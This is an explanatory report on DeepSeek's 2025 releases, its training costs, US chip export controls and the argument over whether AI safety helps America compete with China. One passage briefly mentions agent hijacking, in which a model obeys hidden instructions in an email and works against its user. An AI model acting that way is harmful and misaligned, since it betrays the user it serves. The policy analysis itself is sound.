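# The DeepSeek releases of 2025 and the argument that AI safety helps the United States compete

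## What did DeepSeek release in 2025, and why did it alarm Washington?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that makes large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models, and made it free to download. Within a week, DeepSeek's app topped the chart of free apps on Apple's American App Store, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company on Wall Street had before, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". American officials, companies and AI safety researchers have argued ever since about how to respond, and much of the argument is about whether precautions against the dangers of AI help the United States stay ahead of China or slow it down.

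### The company and its releases

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, came to AI through finance. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and DeepSeek is its subsidiary. Such funds depend on getting as much speed as they can out of their computers. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all technology giants, had that many chips, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). So DeepSeek was well funded from its start in May 2023.

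The releases that matter most for the American debate are these, with dates from DeepSeek's *Change Log*:

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A general-purpose model, which answers straight away |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | A model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | An upgrade of R1; its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.0% to 87.5% |
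| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | A single model that can do either, answer at once or reason first |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | A successor that the company placed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 |

Smaller updates came in between, including an experimental V3.2 in September. When DeepSeek released V3.1, it advertised a feature that made the model run better on Chinese-made chips, according to Daily Sabah's *China's DeepSeek unveils upgraded AI model with domestic chip support*. V4 followed in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September 2026. None of these later releases caused anything like the shock of R1.

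### How DeepSeek made R1, and what it gave away

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before it answers. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 without disclosing its method, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started from the raw version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was right. The training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

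The model trained without examples of good reasoning, but its answers still grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and backtrack, often with the word "wait". Its score on AIME, a hard American competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team produced R1 by adding readable worked examples and further training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

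R1 is also an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. DeepSeek put R1's weights online under a licence that allows commercial use, but it did not release the training data. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) pointed out in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that Meta was the only leading American developer still releasing its best models with open weights. Some regulated industries can hardly use anything else, because they are not allowed to send their data to an outside company. Open weights also let researchers study how a model works internally. But anyone can also train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, a risk that Guo and colleagues acknowledge for R1, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies.

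Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at low cost. DeepSeek did this openly with its own work, collecting about 800,000 sample answers and using them to train six small models that Alibaba and Meta had already released. Three quarters of the samples were correct solutions from a model partway through R1's training. The smaller of the six models run on a good laptop. DeepSeek has also been accused of using distillation to copy American models, because V3's answers often described it as an OpenAI product.

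### How close R1 came to o1, and at what price

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The company's own test results, which Guo and colleagues set beside OpenAI's published figures for o1, bear this out in some subjects better than in others:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems, % correct) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
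| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % solved) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science, % correct) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (editing code in several languages, % correct) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, % correct) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics and contest programming, but o1 kept a modest lead in science and was far ahead on factual recall. There are two reasons for some caution about the close scores. DeepSeek could not easily access o1 from mainland China, so it never ran the two models under the same conditions. And although the team removed known test questions from the training data, its filter could not catch paraphrases, so Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 may have been trained on versions of the older tests.

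In the first week after the R1 paper, some commentators argued that its results were Chinese propaganda. CSIS calls that claim "simply false" because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results. But the model R1 had caught up with was one that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. OpenAI had since announced a stronger successor, o3, which Ball expected it to release within about a month.

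R1's price was more startling than its scores. Developers pay for these models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, as VentureBeat noted, and DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. That made R1 about 27 times cheaper. Companies sometimes sell at a loss, so the ratio is weak evidence about what either model cost to run, though that hardly matters to a customer.

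### What the $5.6 million covered

The best-known figure from the DeepSeek releases is the claim that the company trained its model for less than $6 million, when American companies were spending tens or hundreds of millions on theirs. The figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Many people took it for the cost of R1, and Meyer (2025) presented it that way in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, a report for Fortune.

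The sum is simple. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's leading chip made for the Chinese market. The main stage took just under two months and 2.664 million chip-hours. Two short later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek then assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate, which brings the total for both models to less than $6 million.

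But the figure covers only the final training runs. DeepSeek's report says it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also uses an hourly rental rate instead of the cost of buying the chips and building a data centre, and it leaves out salaries. Ball called it DeepSeek's marginal cost, which is about right, because it is what one more run costs a company that already has the machines, the staff and a working training method.

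Estimates of the rest are much less reliable. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, put High-Flyer and DeepSeek's combined spending on chip servers at $1.63 billion, for a stock of about 50,000 recent Nvidia chips. Nobody outside the company can check these figures, and much of the hardware will have served other purposes, including High-Flyer's trading. Still, the estimate suggests that it was misleading to picture a $6 million company beating billion-dollar ones.

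DeepSeek did cut the cost of training, in several ways. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so each step takes far less computation than its size suggests. DeepSeek also ran much of the arithmetic at lower precision and reworked its software so that chips spent less time waiting for data from one another. According to CSIS, some of these methods were new, while American companies had already found others and kept them private. The gain in efficiency fitted the existing trend, in which better algorithms alone cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. People immediately began arguing about what such cheap training meant for American chip policy.

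### The chip rules that DeepSeek worked under

DeepSeek had H800s because of a flaw in American export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred Chinese buyers from chips that exceeded set limits on processing power and the speed at which chips pass data to one another. Government sources told CSIS they had expected that Nvidia, no longer able to sell China the A100 or the new H100, would need years to design a replacement for the Chinese market, and that Chinese companies would have to use a chip from 2017 in the meantime.

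Nvidia found a faster way, using the tiny electrical fuses it builds into its chips so that a manufacturing defect need not ruin a whole chip. By blowing some of these fuses, it could slow the A100's connections to other chips without reducing its processing power. It sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a cut-down H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Both chips were legal and good enough that for a year there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling of the originals.

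Former officials said that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It did not tighten the limits and block both chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months before that were more than $9 billion, though that total includes chips with little use in AI. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. The new limits did not affect the H800s already in Chinese data centres. According to the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), DeepSeek exploited "gaps and lags" in the controls.

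Some suspected that DeepSeek also had H100s, which were never legal to sell in China, and some Chinese media claimed that it trained R1 on them. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide this. The best evidence for its own account is that many of V3's innovations work around slow connections between chips, which is the H800's limitation. A company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to develop these workarounds. DeepSeek therefore probably trained V3 on H800s, as it said, but it could still have had H100s elsewhere.

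In its last weeks, the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap the number of advanced American chips that most countries could buy, partly to close off indirect routes into China. Ball worried that it might push countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates towards Chinese hardware. When R1 came out, the rule was brand new and the corrected limits were only fifteen months old. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train models by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have much effect.

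### The week after R1

The stock market reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release and just after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in the App Store. The cost figure had been public since December. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, wiping out $593 billion, more than double the previous record for a one-day loss, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1%. Investors feared that if good models could be this cheap, the world would need fewer chips, data centres and power plants than they had paid for. Only days earlier, Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on such infrastructure. Within weeks, ChatGPT had passed DeepSeek again in the app rankings and Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their fall.

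Washington worried more about the American lead in AI than about share prices. After more than two years of chip controls, some observers had expected Chinese developers to be far behind. Cheaper models did not surprise specialists, as CSIS notes, but few had expected them to come from a Chinese laboratory with a team trained almost entirely in China. Trump told House Republicans that same Monday that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". The Hill, in *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*, also reports that he called it potentially "very much a positive development", since American companies might now get the same results for less money. Bresnick expected national security officials to be much less positive.

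On 20 January, the day of his inauguration and of R1's release, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Among other things, the order had required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests with the government. The revocation and the release were unrelated, but David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, soon argued that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because Biden's rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar on its own. Meyer replied that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

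## What is the argument that safety helps the United States compete, and how could DeepSeek test it?

Sacks's complaint about Biden's rules rested on an old idea, that a country in a technology race pays for its precautions in lost speed. Biden's officials had spent much of 2024 arguing the opposite. In their view, which some AI companies and researchers shared, measures that make AI safer and more secure help the United States stay ahead of China. This safety-as-competitiveness argument is really four claims:

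- The security claim is that protecting chips, model weights and model outputs keeps the United States ahead.
- The trust claim is that safer and more secure models win users.
- The cost claim is that safety requirements slow American developers too little to lose them the lead.
- The time claim is that a lead over China gives American developers room to be cautious.

People who agree on one of these often disagree on another, so it matters which of them DeepSeek's success bears on.

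### Protecting the lead

Two weeks before R1 came out, Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, made the security claim to the incoming administration. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Matt Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027. They argued that gains in AI build on one another, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be stronger for decades. They also argued that China needed American chips to compete because its own were worse and scarcer. Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines could therefore give the United States "a head start during a critical window".

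Amodei and Pottinger also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies to train models in countries that could still buy the best chips. Data centres in these countries would get American chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. Amodei and Pottinger rejected the objection that these countries would just buy Chinese chips, arguing that Huawei's were much less capable and that no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China.

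Most of their evidence was about hardware. The head of ASML, the largest maker of chipmaking machines, had said that the controls would leave China 10 to 15 years behind in making advanced chips. But a lag in chips becomes a lag in models only if developers can't get much more out of the chips they have, and DeepSeek was about to show that they could. Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

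The claim covers more than chips. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. That October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that protecting the AI industry from theft and espionage would become a top intelligence priority. He also made the case for trust in the speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024).

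### Trust as a selling point

The trust claim came mostly from the Commerce Department, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. The institute published guidance and tested new models by voluntary agreement with their developers, but it had no power to compel anyone. (The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.) Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, made the claim in an interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024): "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." In November 2024 her boss, Raimondo, told a meeting of government safety institutes much the same thing in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo*.

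Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, offered the analogy that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. The analogy is persuasive for flaws that harm the customer who chose the model, such as leaking the user's data or obeying hidden instructions in an email and working against the user (agent hijacking). Other flaws harm strangers, and a model that helps somebody else make a weapon may still suit an ordinary customer well. So the trust claim is much more plausible for security flaws than for the severe misuse that worries most safety advocates.

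Officials also used the word "trust" for two different effects. Sullivan said that the United States couldn't lead the world if people did not trust its systems, which is a claim about foreign customers choosing between suppliers. But he also said that "uncertainty breeds caution", meaning that American agencies would adopt AI sooner if they knew it was reliable. That could be true even if no customer ever compared American and Chinese models, so DeepSeek's popularity is evidence about customers' choices but very little evidence about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI.

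### The price of precautions

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, argued in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that "you can go faster when you go safer." His example, which Sullivan had also used, was the railway. Early trains had many accidents, but after companies and government agreed on safety standards, trains ran faster and more safely. This is a good example of standards helping an industry, but it doesn't show that a country with standards outruns a rival without them in a race measured in months.

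Buchanan was also defending fairly light measures. He called the administration's approach "a light touch" and said that it had issued no AI regulation. The reporting duty in Biden's order applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as the largest models on the market in mid-2024 had used. When Kelly spoke that July, the Commerce Department had not finished writing the reporting rules. If American companies lost ground to DeepSeek, these rules are unlikely to be the reason. Raimondo went further, saying that governments should not allow the release of an AI system they couldn't certify as safe. That would delay a release whenever the certificate came late.

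A different defence of the cost claim relied on the size of the American lead. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and her co-authors, called fears of China overtaking a regulated America "overblown". Chinese researchers had told Toner and her co-authors that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. Most of the Chinese models they examined ran on Nvidia chips, 17 compared with three on Chinese chips. Chinese developers also faced stricter rules than Americans did, such as a duty to "dispel rumors" spread with their products.

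After R1, the estimate of two or three years was no longer accurate, but the point about Chinese rules held up better. DeepSeek had nearly caught up while subject to those rules, which counts against the view that regulation decides the race. The comparison with safety regulation is loose, though, because many of the Chinese rules govern what a public chatbot may say, and they might burden a developer much less than mandatory safety testing would.

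The forum post *Regulate or Compete?* separates the question of whether regulation slows innovation from the question of whether the American lead is large enough to withstand any slowdown, which are often mixed up. R1 is mainly evidence about the size of the lead and provides little evidence about how much a given rule slows anyone down.

### Spending the lead

The claim that a lead gives developers time for safety work depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner thought that developers might need to pause for about six months at a critical point to make sure they could control a very powerful system. He thought developers with a two-year lead could use part of it for the pause, but those with a two-month lead would have no margin and would almost certainly race ahead. Shortly after R1's release, Amodei suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology,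 that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead for safety.

The arithmetic shows why R1 mattered so much to people who think this way. A six-month pause turns a lead of 24 months into one of 18. If the lead is four months, the gap between o1 and R1, the same pause puts the United States two months behind. (With o3 already announced, the real lead was probably longer.)

A lead over China gives American companies time to be cautious, but they may not use it that way. An American company two years ahead of China may still have an American rival one month behind it, and it could easily use its lead to go faster. Amodei's answer was that a law can bind all the American companies at once, whereas nothing comparable binds China. The time claim therefore also depends on somebody making the companies use the lead for safety.

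Amodei accepts both the security claim and the time claim, but he told ChinaTalk that the standard objection to American safety laws, that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, is "absolutely correct". Chip controls appealed to him because they widen the gap without requiring Americans to speed up, though he admitted that the plan "may be futile". He and Pottinger had also welcomed Trump's promise to cut burdensome regulation. CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), published on the day R1 came out, likewise recommends less red tape together with tighter security for data centres and high-risk models, so someone can accept the security claim without wanting any safety rules.

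Some safety advocates reject the plan for democracies to win a race to human-level AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

### The rival thesis

Accelerationists argue that caution slows AI development and that speed decides who wins the AI race. This argument was familiar in Washington long before DeepSeek. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the site warned that the bill would "let China take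 the lead on AI".

In Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, applied the rival thesis to users, saying that people everywhere would choose American AI as long as it was the best available, much as people in India use WhatsApp. If he is right, safety matters to customers only where it makes a product better, and a Chinese model that is good enough will win users whatever its flaws.

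### What would count as evidence

Each claim can be tested against the DeepSeek releases. The table lists the evidence to expect if the claim is true and the evidence that would count against it.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Chinese developers fall further behind as chip limits tighten, or when American companies stop them copying model outputs | They keep pace anyway, or other countries switch to Chinese chips |
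| Trust | People who learn of a model's security flaws use it less, when they are free to choose | Use keeps growing after the flaws become widely known |
| Cost | Developers release models about as quickly under safety rules as before | Safety rules delay American models by more than the length of the lead |
| Time | Developers take more care when the lead is long and less when it is short | Developers race just as hard with a long lead |

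The security claim is the easiest to defend against contrary evidence, because its supporters can take weak DeepSeek models as a sign that the export controls are working and strong ones as a sign that the controls need tightening. A fair test depends on which rules were in force when a company bought its chips. DeepSeek's H800s were legal under the flawed rules of 2022, so R1 is evidence about those rules. Models that Chinese companies train on chips bought after the rules were corrected are a fairer test of the new ones.

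If the trust claim is right, known security flaws should reduce use, but whether lower use supports the claim depends on who made the decision. If a bank tests DeepSeek's model and rejects it, that supports the claim. If a government orders its staff to delete the app, the officials may have acted on distrust, but the staff had no choice, so the drop in use isn't evidence of what customers want.

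If American companies cut back their safety testing after R1 and blamed Chinese competition, that would support the time claim, though its supporters would hate the outcome. It would be evidence that caution depends on the American lead.

### Why one company is a weak test

DeepSeek is unusual in having a rich hedge fund behind it and a large stock of chips bought before the export controls, so its success doesn't show that other Chinese developers could do the same.

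R1 also differed from o1 in several ways at once. It was far cheaper, nearly as good, free to download and, as later tests found, less secure. Even if millions of people used it, they may have cared about security and decided that the low price made up for the risk. Companies that avoided it may have done so because it was Chinese, not because of any flaw that a test could find. Because the weights are open, an American firm can also run R1 on its own servers, which keeps its data out of China but doesn't remove any weakness in the model itself.

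Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounts for 80 to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor, and that openness is mostly "a red herring". This is one executive's impression, and his company keeps its weights private. But if it is roughly right, security can affect sales only a little, and any effect would be hard to see in overall download figures. Better evidence would come from comparing similar customers before and after they learned of a flaw, or from comparing banks and hospitals with people who only wanted a free chatbot.

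### How to tell whether a reading changed policy

It is just as hard to tell whether DeepSeek changed what the government did, because officials can cite an event to justify a decision they had already made. For example, Sacks used R1 to justify Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order, but Trump's campaign platform had already promised the revocation, as Allen mentioned in his December 2024 interview with Buchanan. A decision therefore counts as a possible effect of R1 only if nobody had planned it earlier.

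A document's wording is also useful evidence, but a mention of China alone is very weak evidence. Transformer traces the industry's use of the race argument back to 2017, and quotes the researcher Samm Sacks on Washington's "open secret": "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A document that names DeepSeek is better evidence, especially if it relies on something R1 made widely known, such as cheap training or the appeal of Chinese open-weight models.

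Officials' stated reasons deserve some weight, though they are easy to give. They are more convincing when they explain the details of a policy. If an official says that DeepSeek's use of a particular chip was the problem, and the government then restricts that chip, the reason fits the action. It fits much less well if the official cites DeepSeek as the reason for a general cut in regulation.

Finally, campaign promises, trade negotiations or lobbying could also explain a change in policy. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to Transformer, and Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". (Transformer's main funder also paid for some of the research behind Biden's controls.) If officials tightened chip controls against Nvidia's wishes soon after R1, and gave DeepSeek as the reason, that would be fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek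 influenced them. If they cut safety rules that the industry had wanted removed for years, that would be much weaker evidence, even if every official involved mentioned DeepSeek.

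## Why did some safety advocates read R1 as a case for tighter chip controls?

Two weeks before R1 came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the incoming Trump administration to tighten export controls on chips. When DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI while working under the existing controls, many commentators concluded that they had failed. On 29 January 2025 Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He wanted a lead over China partly because it would give American developers time to be careful about safety.

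Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and only Anthropic can check some of the essay's figures. But people outside the company, some with little interest in AI safety, soon made very similar arguments.

### Why cheaper training need not mean fewer chips

Amodei started from scaling laws, the finding that training models with more computation makes them smoothly better at a wide range of tasks. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Companies pay for these gains, he argued, because a tenfold increase in spending can be the difference between undergraduate and doctoral-level skill.

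Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a given level keeps falling as developers find better designs and chips improve. Suppose a new method doubles what a company gets out of its computing power. The 40% model would then cost $5 million, and the 60% model would cost $50 million. A company with a $100 million budget could save half of it or spend it all on a model better than any it could have trained before. Amodei said companies nearly always spend it all, because smarter models are worth so much to them.

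Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in ChinaTalk, described two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets smaller companies afford a capability that only the richest had before. The "performance effect" lets companies with large clusters use the same savings to build stronger models. DeepSeek's efficient methods therefore help whoever has the most chips. DeepSeek had published these methods, so American laboratories could use them too, and according to CSIS they already were.

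The spending that followed is more consistent with this account than with investors' fear that the world would need fewer chips. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than their record total for 2024. The price of renting H100s from Amazon also rose after R1, as customers set up DeepSeek's models.

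The performance effect doesn't cancel the access effect, though. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, say when it can help an amateur make a weapon, cheaper training lets more people reach that level no matter which country is ahead. Heim and Huang accepted this. They expected powerful AI to spread despite the controls, and wanted governments to use the time the controls gained to build defences.

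### The arithmetic behind the $5.6 million

Amodei also argued that V3's training cost was unremarkable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier, and he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He estimated that V3 was about as good as a model trained with half the computing power of the American models.

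He gave no exact figure for Claude, so the $40 million here is only an illustration:

$40 million ÷ 4 = $10 million, the cost of an equally good model a year later

$10 million ÷ 2 = $5 million, the cost of a model half as far along the curve

DeepSeek reported $5.576 million, which is almost exactly on the trend. The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Assumed cost of the American model | Trend cost of a model like V3 a year later | V3's reported cost compared with the trend |
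|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | More than twice as high |
| $40 million | $5 million | About the same |
| $80 million | $10 million | Little more than half |

DeepSeek would be exactly on trend if Claude had cost about $45 million, eight times DeepSeek's figure. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", which implies that Claude cost less than $45 million, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this.

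The fourfold rate is easier to check than the twofold discount for V3's quality. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Heim and Ashley Lin, estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, and that better hardware doubles the performance a dollar buys every two years. Over one year, the algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about 2.8 and the hardware by about 1.4, which multiply to about four. The twofold discount is the judgement of Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, but he called it generous to DeepSeek.

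Amodei cautiously accepted reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 recent Nvidia chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. He guessed that the major American laboratories had only two or three times as many. If that is right, DeepSeek was well equipped, and its results were roughly what one would expect from that many chips. To Amodei, the news was that a Chinese company had reached the next point on the cost curve first.

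### Why R1 was easy to match

V3 impressed Amodei much more than R1 did. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning, which was a new, second stage of training. He argued that in January 2025 everyone was spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek's own figures support this, since the step from V3 to R1 cost about $294,000.

When R1 came out, any company with a strong general-purpose model could turn it into a good reasoning model for very little money. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as companies raised their spending on that step to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. The companies with the most chips would then regain their lead.

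Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made the same point to ChinaTalk. He compared R1 and o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which showed that an idea worked long before anyone had built it at full scale. He thought DeepSeek could copy the first step but couldn't jump straight from o1 to o3 as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had far more chips.

### Millions of chips, and one power or two

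Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, he foresaw a "bipolar" world in which both countries had AI that greatly sped up science and weapons development. He feared that China would then gain the advantage even if its AI were only equal to America's, because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base.

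Amodei argued that if China couldn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies having such systems. He hoped this lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI. He offered this only as a possibility, and it is the most speculative step in his argument.

The numbers explain why he was so relaxed about DeepSeek's success. If 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, a million cost about $20 billion. He thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. The controls, he said, were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Reports of smuggling are consistent with this. CSIS cites journalists who spoke to members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. That is at least $800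 million in all, a serious breach of the law but a small fraction of the price of a million chips. (There may of course be networks that no journalist has found.)

Chinese spies might steal a finished American model, which would save China the cost of training it. Brundage addressed a similar worry, that Chinese companies would copy American models through distillation. He said that even if both countries had the same superhuman model, the one with more chips could run many more copies and set them to work on many more problems. The same argument applies to a stolen model, because the thief would still need chips to run it, though a modest number might be enough for a cyberattack.

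### Had the controls already failed?

Heim and Huang argued that R1 came out too soon to judge the controls. The first rules were more than two years old, but they said the real restrictions began only in October 2023, when the Commerce Department blocked the H800. Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled with chips before then. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt when those companies had to replace or expand their data centres, while American companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. RAND adds that if the first rules had worked, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100.

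People who wanted little AI regulation made the same argument, so the case for chip controls doesn't depend on sharing Amodei's worries about safety. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that the controls "have not yet had an opportunity to fully bite" because a new generation of chips takes two to three years to reach users. It also predicts that safety rules based on controlling the release of models like R1 would probably fail.

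Heim and Huang also expected the controls to hurt a company's whole business more than any single training run. AI companies typically used 60 to 80% of their computing power to serve customers, and reasoning models need even more because they generate so much text for each answer. When millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's app, it suffered long outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it far more likely that DeepSeek ran out of computing power.

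Amodei, Heim and Huang, RAND and FAI all wanted the government to stop sales of the H20. The chip is poor for training but good for running models, because it can move data in and out of memory quickly. Reinforcement learning also relies on running a model repeatedly to produce attempts at each problem, so the H20 may have helped with R1 even though it was no use for V3.

The weak point of the lag argument is that supporters who said in 2025 that the controls needed more time could say the same in 2027. Amodei at least gave dates. He also claimed that the controls were already "working and adapting", because DeepSeek seemed to have a mixture of H800s, H20s and some H100s rather than only the best chips. DeepSeek never confirmed the reports of this mixture, and most of the chips in it were legal when Nvidia shipped them. The mixture does suggest that DeepSeek couldn't buy as many H100s as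 it wanted. But Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, and if so, the controls had not yet limited it much.

### Did the controls make DeepSeek better?

The most direct attack on Amodei's view, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), appeared on the same day as his essay. It argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, but DeepSeek's engineers had to find better methods because they couldn't simply buy more chips. "Scarcity fosters innovation", Brookings writes. It expects that China will one day make its own advanced chips and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings also points to two older problems, a busy black market and the ability of Chinese companies to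 rent chips in other countries. It would prefer to outrun China through investment at home and light regulation.

Brundage argued that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the government should take chips away from American companies, which nobody proposes. He conceded that the controls had probably pushed DeepSeek to find some efficient methods sooner. But he said that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive", and that a company that can use its chips well still gains from having more.

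Amodei conceded less, writing that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated. CSIS takes a position between them, arguing that the H800's limits influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for, but that every leading AI company was already looking for savings and DeepSeek's parent had been obsessed with efficient computing before any controls existed. RAND adds that a chip shortage can also hinder innovation, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek's methods may have come from having a large cluster to experiment on.

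In a July 2024 interview that CSIS quotes, six months before R1 made him famous, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had never been short of money and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". This is good evidence that the controls were holding DeepSeek back, although a chief executive who wants them lifted has a reason to complain about them.

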